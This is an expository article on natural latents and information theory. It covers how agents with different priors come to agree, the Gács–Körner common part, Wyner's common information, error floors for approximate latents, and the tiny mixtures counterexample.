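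In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a counterpart always exists with errors of a similar size. That August they announced their own proof. They first resampled the latent from one observable, which makes one of the redundancy conditions hold exactly. They then considered a latent with all three errors at least as small, chosen so that no error could be reduced without increasing another. They argued that any two values of such a latent that could occur with the same data must imply the same distribution for one of the observables. Merging those values therefore increases no error, and after all such mergers the data determine the latent.

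In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how the proof failed. They had planned to work through it and improve its bound, but after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the step could increase the error without limit. The translation theorem still held, but Wentworth and Lorell had moved to deterministic latents because they believed this lost no generality, and they no longer had a proof of that.

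Although the argument was flawed, Harwood and Gillen still thought its conclusion was true. They numerically compared the sum of the three errors for the best stochastic latent with the sum for the best deterministic one. When both observables had two possible values, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. With three possible values, a long search gave ratios of around 1.79, apart from a few larger ones, which they attributed to optimiser failures.

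They also noted that some simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error but leaves all the mutual information unexplained, while a copy of X1 mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2). For two fair bits that agree 89 per cent of the time, each has an error of half a bit. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these. A commenter then gave a counterexample in which two strings have identical first halves and unrelated random second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but a constant or a copy of either string has a large error.

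Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and he did not attempt a prose version. The proof shows that for any latent over two observables with finitely many values, there is a variable determined by the data whose three errors total at most 1,771 times the total for the original latent. A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, but another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean and found that the proof established his version too.

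The answer to the bounty's question is therefore yes, but the constant is too large to be of much practical use. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, Alice would need a stochastic one with a total error below 0.00006 bits. Other contributors have since reported Lean proofs that reduce the constant to 96, which relaxes her requirement to about 0.001 bits. They also report a proof for any number of observables, and that the constant cannot be lower than about 1.95, so the factor of 1.82 was not quite the worst case. For the exact bias of a coin, with redundancy errors of about half a bit each over two long runs, a constant of 96 guarantees only that the total error is at most 96 bits, while a constant of 2 would guarantee at most 2 bits.

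## When different priors lead to the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that two agents "have converged" on the same predictions, but leaves open how. The classical answer is that the predictions of Bayesian agents who see the same data converge if neither agent has ruled out anything the other considers possible. But their predictions generally become identical only in the limit of unlimited data, and predictions that are only close in total variation don't guarantee that the agents' natural latents match.

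### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem in 1962. Let P_A and P_B be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to events in an infinite sequence of observations. Suppose that Alice gives positive probability to every event to which Bob does, a condition called *absolute continuity*. After n shared observations, let d_n be the total variation distance between their predictions about everything still to come. Then

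d_n → 0 with P_B-probability 1

Bob is therefore certain that Alice's predictions will merge with his. If the condition also holds with their roles reversed, Alice is certain of it too. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, follows the likelihood ratio Z_n, the probability Bob gave to the first n observations divided by the probability Alice gave to them. By Alice's probabilities, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property must settle down to a limit, Z. The distance between the agents' predictions is

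d_n = E_A[ |Z − Z_n| given the data ] / (2 Z_n)

where E_A is Alice's expectation. The numerator goes to zero because the ratio settles, and Bob is certain that the denominator settles at a positive number. Roughly, if the agents kept making substantially different predictions, the data would keep moving the ratio.

QuantEcon illustrates this with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin and have different Beta priors over its probability of heads. After seeing k heads in n flips, an agent with a Beta(a, b) prior gives heads a probability of (a + k)/(a + b + n) on the next flip. The sceptic's Beta(1, 8) prior gives heads an initial probability of 0.11, and the optimist's Beta(8, 1) prior gives it 0.89. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65, their predictions for the next flip were about 0.01 apart after 600 flips, but their predictions about the entire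 future were still 0.23 apart, down from 0.99. After 10,000 flips, the distance between their predictions about the entire future averages 0.058.

The two distances differ because small disagreements about single flips add up over a long future. For natural latents, only the predictions about X1 and X2 matter, and these are usually finite blocks of data. Agents can come to agree on any fixed number of upcoming observations, which game theorists call *weak merging*, without ever agreeing on the whole future. For example, suppose Alice expects every measurement in a series to average 0, while Bob expects the m-th to average 2/√m, with the same random noise. Their forecasts of the next thousand measurements become arbitrarily close, but d_n stays at 1, the largest possible value, because the differences shrink too slowly. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) calls *absolute continuity* "essentially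 a necessary condition for merging" in the strong sense, but weak merging can occur without it.

When the condition holds in only one direction, the agents can disagree about whether their predictions will merge. Suppose Bob's prior is uniform over biases below one half, and Alice's is uniform over all biases. Bob is certain that their predictions will merge. Alice thinks there is an even chance that the bias is above one half. If it is, Bob will never accept that, and the distance between their predictions will go to 1.

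Read this way, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about what the agents believe will happen, a limitation that *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) emphasises. It does not cover the simulated coin, because the sceptic and the optimist spread their priors over a continuum of biases and so give probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65. They still merge with each other, by a different theorem about how posteriors behave when there are only a few unknown quantities. But they never merge with someone who knows that the bias is 0.65, because that person is certain of a long-run share to which they give probability zero. All three nevertheless make nearly the same prediction for the next flip.

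### A grain of truth

If Alice's prior includes Bob's as one of its possibilities, there is also a limit on how much she can lose before her predictions match his. Suppose that she gives weight α to the hypothesis that Bob's probabilities are right:

P_A = α · P_B + (1 − α) · R

where R covers everything else she considers possible. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, a study of players who learn to predict each other, Kalai and Lehrer call this kind of positive weight a "grain of truth".

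A standard score for a forecaster is *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. Alice gives every sequence of observations at least α times the probability that Bob does, so her total log loss exceeds his by at most log₂(1/α) bits, however long the sequence is. If the data come from Bob's distribution, her expected excess loss on each observation is the KL divergence from his prediction to hers. These divergences are never negative, and their expected sum over all observations, D(P_B ‖ P_A), is also at most log₂(1/α).

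With a weight of one in a thousand, for instance, Alice loses at most about 10 bits in total. Her expected excess loss therefore exceeds 0.01 bits on fewer than 1,000 observations, even if the data never end.

A prior can contain a grain of another prior without listing it as a separate hypothesis. The density of Beta(50, 50) is never more than about 8 times that of the uniform prior, so we can write the uniform prior as a mixture that gives Beta(50, 50) a weight of about 1/8. An agent with the uniform prior therefore loses at most 3 bits to one with Beta(50, 50). Beta(50, 50) contains no grain of the uniform prior, because its density falls to zero as the bias approaches 0 or 1. If the bias is drawn from the uniform prior, the agent with Beta(50, 50) still has a finite expected total loss, of about 40 bits.

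Alice could guarantee a grain of truth for as many hypotheses as possible by using a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. The weight halves for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. If Bob's hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, Alice's expected loss relative to him is at most about 1,000 bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states this bound in terms of the true environment rather than Bob's hypothesis.

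These bounds assume that Alice computes her mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens if she only approximates it, as a trained neural network might. If her approximation is within η bits of the exact mixture, measured by KL divergence, then her expected excess loss on a hypothesis of weight α is at most about

1.6 × ( log₂(1/α) + η/α ) bits

For a weight of one in a thousand and an approximation error of 0.1 bits, this is about 174 bits. They also showed that a penalty of order η/α can occur. An approximation can predict badly after an opening sequence that is very unlikely under the full mixture but certain under Bob's hypothesis. This hardly affects the average error, but if Bob is right, Alice will make these bad predictions. When Li and Teng averaged over hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the extra squared prediction error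 was only of order η.

### Where agreement fails

The simplest failures come from *dogmatic* priors, which rule out possibilities in advance. If one agent is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, neither will learn anything from the flips. Their predictions for the next flip will always differ by 0.45, and their predictions for the whole future will remain as far apart as possible.

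Priors can also fail in less obvious ways when a model has infinitely many unknown quantities, as it does when the complete shape of a distribution is unknown. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) studied estimating the centre of a distribution when the shape of the errors is also unknown. They used a Dirichlet prior over shapes, a common choice that seems flexible enough. The posterior can still fail to concentrate on the true centre, however much data comes in, even though the prior's support contains the truth.

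An earlier theorem by Joseph Doob implies that an agent's own prior gives such failures probability zero. But a second agent's prior may give them positive probability, and then the condition for merging does not hold.

Giving a prior wider support does not guarantee that it will lead to the truth. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) starts with a type of prior that always leads to the truth about an unknown distribution over the integers, and shows that mixing in a single fixed distribution can make the posterior inconsistent. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) shows that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which brings the sceptic and the optimist together, fails in even the simplest infinite-dimensional models. Agents with complicated models need not disagree, however. *On A Necessary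 Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) recounts conditions that ensure consistency, usually by requiring the prior to give enough weight to distributions near the truth and not too much to very complex ones.

Even when agents are certain to merge, they may take a very long time. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a coin is fair for its first million flips, but Alice gives probability 1/2, and Bob 1/100, to its landing heads every time after that. Each has a large grain of the other's prior, but the first million flips give them no evidence about their disagreement, so their predictions for the next thousand flips are still 0.49 apart. A few more flips then resolve the disagreement. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that under absolute continuity weak merging proceeds at a rate of 1/√t, except at a vanishing share of times, but this long-run rate doesn't limit the initial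 delay. The distance between two agents' predictions can also rise before it falls.

The theorem also assumes that both agents see the same data. If they watch different flips of the same coin, their predictions for the next flip still converge, but more slowly. For a coin of bias 0.7, two agents who each watch their own 10,000 flips will typically differ by about 0.006 in the share of heads they observe. This is about three times the difference that remains between predictions from a uniform and a Beta(50, 50) prior after 10,000 shared flips. If Alice and Bob observe different kinds of things, their predictions may not converge at all. Aumann's agreement theorem allows private information, but it requires a common prior and applies only once the agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge.

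Finally, Alice may need to predict Bob himself. Kalai and Lehrer showed that two players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. But each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the other, so one player's best response may be a strategy that the other had ruled out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this circularity. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of environments that includes the Bayesian agents who reason about that class. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

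### Three priors on one coin

Suppose three agents have different priors over a latent, the bias of a coin. The first has a uniform prior, the second has a Beta(50, 50) prior, and the third is certain that the coin is fair. All three give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip.

They then watch 10,000 flips, of which 7,000 are heads. The first agent now gives heads a probability of 0.700 and the second gives it 0.698. The third still gives it 0.5, although the flips provide nearly 1,200 bits of evidence for a bias of 0.7 over a fair coin. If she had instead been 99.9 per cent certain of a fair coin and had given the remaining 0.1 per cent to the uniform prior, about 110 flips with the same share of heads would have brought her to even odds between the two.

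Back at the start, let X1 and X2 be the first and second batches of 1,000 flips, and let the latent be the majority side of the first batch, as in Carol's example. Its redundancy error, given only the second batch, is roughly the share of the prior within 0.03 of one half. This is Carol's 0.06 bits for the uniform prior and 0.45 bits for Beta(50, 50), though a closer approximation for Beta(50, 50) gives 0.43. For the third agent, the error is close to one bit.

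| Prior over the bias | Probability of heads after 7,000 in 10,000 | Information shared by two batches before any data | Redundancy error of the majority side before any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.700 | about 3.9 bits | about 0.06 bits |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.698 | about 1.3 bits | about 0.45 bits |
| Certain that it is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | about 1 bit |

Under the third agent's prior, the two batches are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent, and the only one up to relabelling. The first two agents expect the batches to resemble each other, but the second expects most coins to be nearly fair, so for that agent the majority side in one batch predicts the majority side in the other less reliably than it does for the first.

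All three agents still mean the same thing by "the majority side of the first batch", because it is the same function of the same flips for each of them. Their priors change how well the second batch reveals that side, and so how close the latent comes to being natural.

Shared evidence can bring the first two agents' redundancy errors together, but with a single coin, the latent then gives them almost no new information. After the 10,000 flips, both are practically certain, without looking at either of the next two batches, that each will have a majority of heads. The redundancy error of the majority side is therefore practically zero, but so is its entropy. The next two batches share less than 0.01 bits of information in total, because the agents already know the bias so precisely.

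Convergence is more useful when agents see many separate examples of the same kind of system. Suppose a mint makes coins whose biases follow either Beta(1, 1) or Beta(50, 50). Alice thinks the first is much more likely, and Bob thinks the second is. Each coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. A coin that lands heads 1,600 times in 2,000 flips is about a hundred million times more likely under Beta(1, 1) than under Beta(50, 50). After seeing one such coin, Alice and Bob make almost the same predictions about the next, with a slight difference because each still gives a tiny and different probability to Beta(50, 50). They still don't know the next coin's bias, so its two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and both agents now put the redundancy error of the majority side at about 0.06 bits.

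## Different priors and exact natural latents

Alice and Bob had to see a lopsided coin from the mint before their predictions about the next coin converged. When natural latents are exact, agents often don't need such evidence. If two agents rule out the same outcomes and each has an exact natural latent, the two latents are the same function of the observables, however much the agents disagree about the probabilities. This follows from a construction that the information theorists Peter Gács and János Körner published in 1973.

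### The common part

Suppose X1 and X2 each have finitely many possible values. We can draw a graph with a node for each value of X1 and a node for each value of X2, and connect a value of X1 to a value of X2 whenever the agent gives the pair a probability greater than zero. The graph splits into connected components, which are groups of values that can be reached from each other by following the lines. The *common part* of X1 and X2, written J, is the label of the component that contains the observed values. J is a redund because each value of X1 or X2 belongs to only one component.

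J is also the largest redund. Let R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) be any other redund. If a value of X1 has lines to two values of X2, then f2 must give the same result for both, since both results must equal f1 at that value of X1. Likewise, f1 must give the same result for any two values of X1 that share a neighbour. R therefore stays the same along any path of lines, so it is constant within each component and is a function of J.

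This construction depends only on which probabilities are zero, so two agents whose priors have the same support get the same graph and the same common part. This is an advantage when agents have different priors, although Ahlswede and Körner grant in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (2006, written in 1974) that it may seem unsatisfactory in a measure of shared information. The number of bits in J can still differ between the agents, because it depends on the probabilities of the components as well as on the graph, as *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information* (2016) makes explicit.

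An agent who considers more outcomes possible draws extra lines, which can join components but cannot split them. So if Alice considers possible everything that Bob does, every exact redund of hers is also an exact redund for him, though his common part may be more detailed than hers. For finite observables, this assumption about Alice is also the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, under which Bob is certain that her predictions will merge with his.

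Adding noise to a latent does not avoid these limits. Suppose a latent meets the weaker form of redundancy exactly, so that once we know either observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. Ahlswede and Körner show, by the same argument of following the lines, that the latent's distribution must then be the same given every possible pair of values within a component. J therefore contains all the information such a latent gives about the observables. If the graph has only one component, the latent gives no information about them. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that a connected graph is enough for this, even if some pairs of values are impossible.

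### When the common part is a natural latent

An exact natural latent is a redund, so it is a function of J. It is also a mediator, so by Theorem 1 it determines J. J is therefore the only candidate, up to relabelling, and it is a natural latent if X1 and X2 are independent within each component. Wentworth and Lorell express this condition as the observables being independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

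For example, let X1 and X2 each range over the numbers 1 to 4. Alice and Bob both believe the two numbers always fall in the same block, either {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and that each number is chosen independently and uniformly within the block. Alice thinks the blocks are equally likely, but Bob gives {1, 2} a probability of 90 per cent. Their predictions differ widely. Alice gives the pair (3, 4) a probability of 1/8 and Bob gives it 1/40, and the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.4. But they draw the same graph, with one component for each block, and the block is an exact natural latent for both. Its entropy is 1 bit for Alice and 0.47 bits for Bob.

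A third agent, Dana, agrees with Alice about the blocks and about which pairs are possible, but she thinks the two numbers are equal 80 per cent of the time, where Alice expects 50. Her common part is still the block, but it leaves 0.28 bits of dependence unexplained, so it does not mediate. Since J was the only candidate, Dana has no exact natural latent.

Alice's latent still translates into Dana's model. The block is an exact redund under Dana's probabilities too, so any exact mediator that Dana uses determines it. This requires only that Dana rules out every pair that Alice rules out, and that Dana's latent explains all the dependence in Dana's model. Dana does not need to have a natural latent of her own or make the same predictions as Alice.

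Now suppose pairs of numbers keep arriving, nobody knows how often each block occurs, and Alice and Bob have different priors over this frequency. Their predictions will usually differ after any finite number of pairs, but both still expect the next two numbers to be independent within their block. The block is therefore an exact natural latent for both agents at every stage, including before the first pair. The same holds whenever agents disagree only about the probabilities of a mediating latent's values, as long as two different values can never produce the same X1 or the same X2.

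The coins in the previous section do not meet this last requirement. Any bias strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any sequence of flips, so for two batches of flips the graph is connected and J is a constant. This constant is a natural latent only for the agent who is certain the coin is fair. The agents with uniform and Beta(50, 50) priors have no exact natural latent, because they believe the batches are dependent and conditioning on a constant does not remove that dependence.

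### Carrying an exact latent over to another agent

Alice may also want to know how good her latent will be under the probabilities of someone like Dana. Let Λ be one of Alice's exact natural latents, with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), and let δ = D(P_B ‖ P_A) be the KL divergence from Bob's predictions to hers.

If δ is finite, Bob assigns zero probability to anything that Alice rules out. Alice is certain that f1(X1) and f2(X2) agree, so Bob is too, and Λ is an exact redund for him.

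Mediation can fail for Bob, but by at most δ bits. This follows from a rule in the appendix of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which they call Factorization Transfer. If a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly, and D(P ‖ Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the same diagram to within ε. Here Q is Alice's distribution and P is Bob's, and the diagram is the one in which Λ points to X1 and X2. Because Alice's distribution factorises in this way, the divergence between the agents splits into four parts:

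δ = D( P_B(Λ) ‖ P_A(Λ) )
 + D( P_B(X1 | Λ) ‖ P_A(X1 | Λ) )
 + D( P_B(X2 | Λ) ‖ P_A(X2 | Λ) )
 + I_B(X1; X2 | Λ)

where the two middle terms are averages over Bob's probabilities for Λ, and I_B is mutual information under his distribution. The last term is the mediation error of Alice's latent for Bob. None of the other terms can be negative, so the mediation error is at most δ.

The split also shows that agents can disagree about how common each value of the latent is, or about how each observable behaves given the latent, without creating any mediation error. When Bob gives the blocks 90/10 odds, his prior is 0.53 bits from Alice's, but all of it comes from the block weights, so the block still mediates perfectly for him. Dana's prior is only 0.28 bits from Alice's, but all of it comes from the dependence within blocks, so her mediation error is as large as the bound allows.

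Now suppose that Bob has a natural latent of his own, M, which may be only approximate. Theorem 1, applied under Bob's probabilities in both directions, gives

H(Λ | M) ≤ I_B(X1; X2 | M)

H(M | Λ) ≤ δ + H(M | X1) + H(M | X2)

The bound on how much uncertainty Bob's latent M leaves about Alice's latent Λ does not contain δ. If δ is 5 bits and each of M's errors is 0.01 bits, then M leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Λ, while Λ may leave up to 5.02 bits about M. Bob will therefore have Alice's concept even when their predictions are far apart, but Alice may not have his.

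This asymmetry is real, because Bob may believe in shared structure that Alice doesn't believe in. Suppose Alice thinks X1 and X2 are independent and all sixteen pairs are equally likely, while Bob believes in equally likely blocks. Her natural latent is a constant and his is the block. The divergence from his predictions to hers is exactly 1 bit, which is also how much uncertainty her constant leaves about his block.

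Alice's predictions here are the same as an even mixture of Bob's and those of someone who thinks the two numbers always fall in different blocks. If she treats these as two hypotheses about a long series of pairs, each with weight one half, the first pair rules out one of them. If both numbers fall in the same block, her predictions for all later pairs are identical to Bob's, and the block becomes an exact natural latent for her as well. In general, a grain of truth of weight α limits δ to log₂(1/α) bits, which is 1 bit here.

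The order of the divergence matters. Suppose Alice is certain that both numbers fall in the same block, with each block equally likely, while Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that they fall in different blocks. The total variation distance between their predictions is only 0.001, but δ is infinite, and the block is no longer an exact redund for Bob. The loss is small in this case. If Bob uses the block that contains X1 as his latent, seeing only X2 leaves him 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it. A latent that holds many bits can lose much more, as in the tiny mixtures counterexample. The transfer result also requires Alice's latent to be exact under her own probabilities. For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their guarantee is not robust when the agents agree only approximately on the observables.

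### Why exact natural latents are rare

In *The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell warn that "probabilities of zero are extremely load-bearing for natural latents in the exact case". The graph shows why one per cent of noise was enough to spoil the example of the random bit and its copy. Without noise, the graph has two components, one for each value of the bit. The noise adds the two missing lines, which connect the components, so the common part drops from 1 bit to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.955 bits.

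Even when the support is right, the probabilities have to satisfy exact equations. A distribution over the sixteen pairs of numbers from 1 to 4 has fifteen free parameters, but only five if the block is an exact natural latent: the weight of one block, and within each block one probability for X1 and one for X2. An agent who estimated all sixteen probabilities from data would almost never get such a distribution.

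Exact natural latents also conflict somewhat with the previous section's advice that agents who want their opinions to merge should avoid ruling things out. Suppose an agent has a uniform prior over how often the two numbers fall in different blocks. After n pairs in which this never happened, she gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next pair. After 1,000 such pairs, the block has a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits. The error keeps falling as more of these pairs come in but never reaches zero, so she never has an exact natural latent that carries any information. The same is true of an agent who allows for the occasional faulty sensor or misread number.

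Continuous quantities often have no informative common part. A series of LessWrong posts that began in July 2026 with *Introduction* studies jointly Gaussian observables, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. If two such observables have a correlation below one, their common part is constant, because no informative function of one always matches a function of the other. More generally, in any jointly Gaussian system without perfect correlations, a latent that satisfies redundancy exactly is independent of all the observables.

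Observers cannot extract more per copy by using many copies of the data and accepting a small chance of disagreement. Suppose one observer sees a long run of independent copies of X1 and another sees the matching copies of X2. Each computes a string from their own run, and the chance that the strings differ must go to zero as the runs get longer. Gács and Körner proved that the strings can hold at most H(J) bits per copy in the long run.

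With 1,000 noisy bits, for instance, the observers could each write down exactly what they see, but their strings would match less than 1 per cent of the time. The definition of an approximate natural latent allows such mismatches and measures the error in bits. The 1,000-bit string is a latent with a redundancy error of 45 bits, which is large in absolute terms but small relative to the 1,000 bits it holds.

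### Wyner's common information

The common part is the most that an observer can work out from either observable with certainty. In 1975, Aaron Wyner of Bell Laboratories studied the opposite quantity, the least that a latent must contain to explain all the dependence. *Wyner's common information* is the smallest amount of information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry:

C(X1; X2) = min I(X1, X2; Λ), over all Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

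Wyner's original paper started from a simple case, which Tan (2021) reproduces in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*. If X1 consists of a shared variable V and a private part, X2 consists of V and another private part, and V and the two private parts are all independent, then the entropy of V is the natural measure of what X1 and X2 have in common. Wyner asked how far an arbitrary pair can be described this way.

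He also interpreted C in terms of two machines that cannot communicate. One has to produce copies of X1 and the other matching copies of X2. Each has unlimited private randomness, but they also need a shared stream of random bits. C is the lowest rate at which this stream can run if their joint output is to have approximately the right distribution.

The common part, the mutual information and Wyner's quantity always come in the same order:

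H(J) ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C(X1; X2)

*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states that either inequality becomes an equality only if J mediates between X1 and X2. An exact natural latent therefore exists when all three numbers are equal, and otherwise all three are different. Ahlswede and Körner proved that equality on one side implies equality on the other, a result they called "somewhat surprising".

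| Distribution | Common part (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner's common information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: blocks 50/50, independent within | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob: blocks 90/10, independent within | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Dana: blocks 50/50, equal numbers 80% of the time | 1 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| Random bit and copy with 1% noise | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |

Without noise, all the entries for the noisy bit would be 1. One per cent of noise removes the whole common part but lowers Wyner's quantity by only 0.005 bits. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that Wyner's common information, unlike the Gács–Körner quantity, changes continuously with the distribution. Agents who make nearly the same predictions about finite observables therefore need nearly the same amount of information for a full explanation, even if only one of them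 has a common part, though their explanations may differ in content.

Wyner believed he had found the right notion of common information. Ahlswede and Körner disagreed, partly because they thought common information should not exceed mutual information. They also argued that the search for a single right notion is meaningless, since each proposal applies to a different coding problem. In the theory of natural latents, two of these notions set limits on the information in a latent. Redundancy keeps it at or below the common part, and mediation keeps it at or above Wyner's quantity, so for most distributions no latent can meet both requirements exactly.

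### The sum rule and the error floor

The 2026 series turns this gap into a limit on the errors. It uses the weaker form of redundancy. By the chain rule for mutual information, the two redundancy errors are

I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(Λ; X1)

I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1) + I(X1; X2 | Λ) − I(X1; X2)

When we add the two lines, I(Λ; X1) cancels, and the result is a *sum rule* that holds for every latent and every distribution over two observables:

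sum of the redundancy errors = [ I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) ] + mediation error

Any information a latent carries beyond what X1 and X2 share, and any dependence it fails to explain, adds to its redundancy error. For an exact mediator, the last term is zero and the bracket is at least C(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2). Its two redundancy errors therefore add up to at least the gap between the last two columns of the table, which is 0.43 bits for Dana and 0.04 bits for the noisy bit.

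Accepting some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors, but *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) shows that all three errors can be zero only if X1 and X2 are independent within each component of the graph. If a distribution over finitely many values fails this condition, there is a positive error level below which it has no approximate natural latents.

For two Gaussian observables with correlation ρ, the floor is exactly log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This is the difference between their Wyner common information, ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] bits, and their mutual information, ½ log₂[1/(1 − ρ²)] bits. The mediator that achieves this minimum is Gaussian, and each observable is √ρ times the latent plus private noise. By symmetry, its two redundancy errors are equal, at ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits each, which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches one. For any exact mediator, the larger of the two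 errors is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved the more general problem in which the latent may leave some dependence unexplained. Their minimum covers all possible latents, including those that are not Gaussian. The 2026 series combines their formula with the sum rule to get the full trade-off. If the mediation error is γ bits, let α be the correlation at which two Gaussians would share γ bits. The larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least

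½ log₂[ (1 + ρ) / (1 + α) ] bits

and a Gaussian latent achieves this bound. A little tolerance helps a lot at first. With a correlation of 0.9, the observables share 1.20 bits. Leaving 0.05 of those bits unexplained lowers the redundancy error from 0.46 to 0.30 bits. The best compromise, where the mediation error and both redundancy errors are equal, is at α = ρ/(1 + ρ).

| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner's common information (bits) | Least redundancy error per observable, exact mediator (bits) | Each error at the best compromise (bits) |
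|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The errors grow with the correlation, but they matter less because the observables share far more information. At a correlation of 0.5, the two redundancy errors of the best exact mediator add up to 0.58 bits, nearly three times the information the observables share. At 0.99, they add up to about a third of the shared information. If the observables become identical, the errors drop suddenly to zero, since either observable can then serve as the latent.

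The noisy bit's floor shrinks smoothly to zero along with the noise, without this sudden drop. A bit has only two values, so an observer with precise enough observations can identify the right one almost every time. But more precise observations of a continuous quantity still leave its later decimal places uncertain.

The half-bit is therefore not a universal constant, and *Introduction* states that the real world is not even approximately jointly Gaussian. The sum rule is general, but getting a number from it requires Wyner's quantity or its relaxed version. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) notes that no explicit formula for the relaxed version is known for most distributions, including that of two random bits that sometimes differ.

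Each observable can have many features, as when two camera feeds each show an object's position, shape and colour. Sula and Gastpar show that one can always rotate Gaussian observables into independent pairs of features. The latent that carries the least information for a given mediation error then reduces every strongly correlated pair to the same leftover correlation and ignores the pairs already below it. Two agents with slightly different priors might place a pair on different sides of this threshold, so that one agent's latent includes a feature that the other's leaves out. The difference is small near the threshold. If the leftover correlation is 0.49, a feature with a correlation of 0.50 adds only 0.02 bits to the latent.

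The error floor is a property of a single distribution, so it applies even to agents with identical priors. Suppose Alice and Bob both give X1 and X2 a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.99. Alice's latent is the mediator that achieves Wyner's minimum, and Bob's latent is X1 itself. Both latents mediate exactly, and the agents agree on every prediction. Yet someone who knows Bob's latent could learn half a bit about Alice's by looking at X2. A mismatch of this size between two agents' latents is therefore not evidence that their priors differ.

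## When predictions are only close: the tiny mixtures counterexample

A finite KL divergence from Bob's predictions to Alice's makes her exact natural latent an exact redund for him too, because he must rule out whatever she rules out. But most natural latents are approximate, so Alice will usually give a small positive probability to a mismatch, in which X1 and X2 indicate different values of the latent. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove something similar for this case. Roughly, they wanted to show that

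*if two agents' predictions are within ε bits of each other by KL divergence, then their natural latents contain the same information about the observables, to within a fixed multiple of ε.*

Agents with close predictions can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) describes two agents whose predictions are 50 bits apart and whose natural latents differ by a million bits.

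### A channel that copies its input or outputs noise

Let X1 be a string of a million bits that goes into a communication channel, and let X2 be the million bits that come out. There are two hypotheses about the channel. Under *copying*, X1 is uniformly random and X2 is identical to it. Under *noise*, X1 and X2 are both uniformly random and have nothing to do with each other. (Wentworth and Lorell imagine that in this case Comcast, an American cable company, maintains the hardware.)

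Each hypothesis has an exact natural latent. Under copying, it is the string itself, which holds a million bits. There is no dependence to explain under noise, so the latent is a constant, which holds zero bits.

Alice is almost certain of copying and Bob is almost certain of noise, but each gives the other hypothesis a weight of 2^-50, or about one in 10^15:

P_A = (1 − 2^-50) · copying + 2^-50 · noise

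P_B = 2^-50 · copying + (1 − 2^-50) · noise

If the strings match, as Alice expects, she gives the observed pair a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. Bob gives it 2^-50 times as much, nearly all of it from the small weight he puts on copying, so the observation is 50 bits of evidence for Alice's predictions over Bob's. If the strings differ, as Bob expects, he gives the observed pair a probability of about 2^-2,000,000 and Alice gives it 2^-50 times as much, which is 50 bits of evidence for Bob's predictions. The KL divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions.

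The small weights make this number so low. The divergence between the two pure hypotheses is a million bits from copying to noise and infinite from noise to copying. A weight of 2^-50 on the other hypothesis caps both at 50 bits, by the same reasoning as for a grain of truth.

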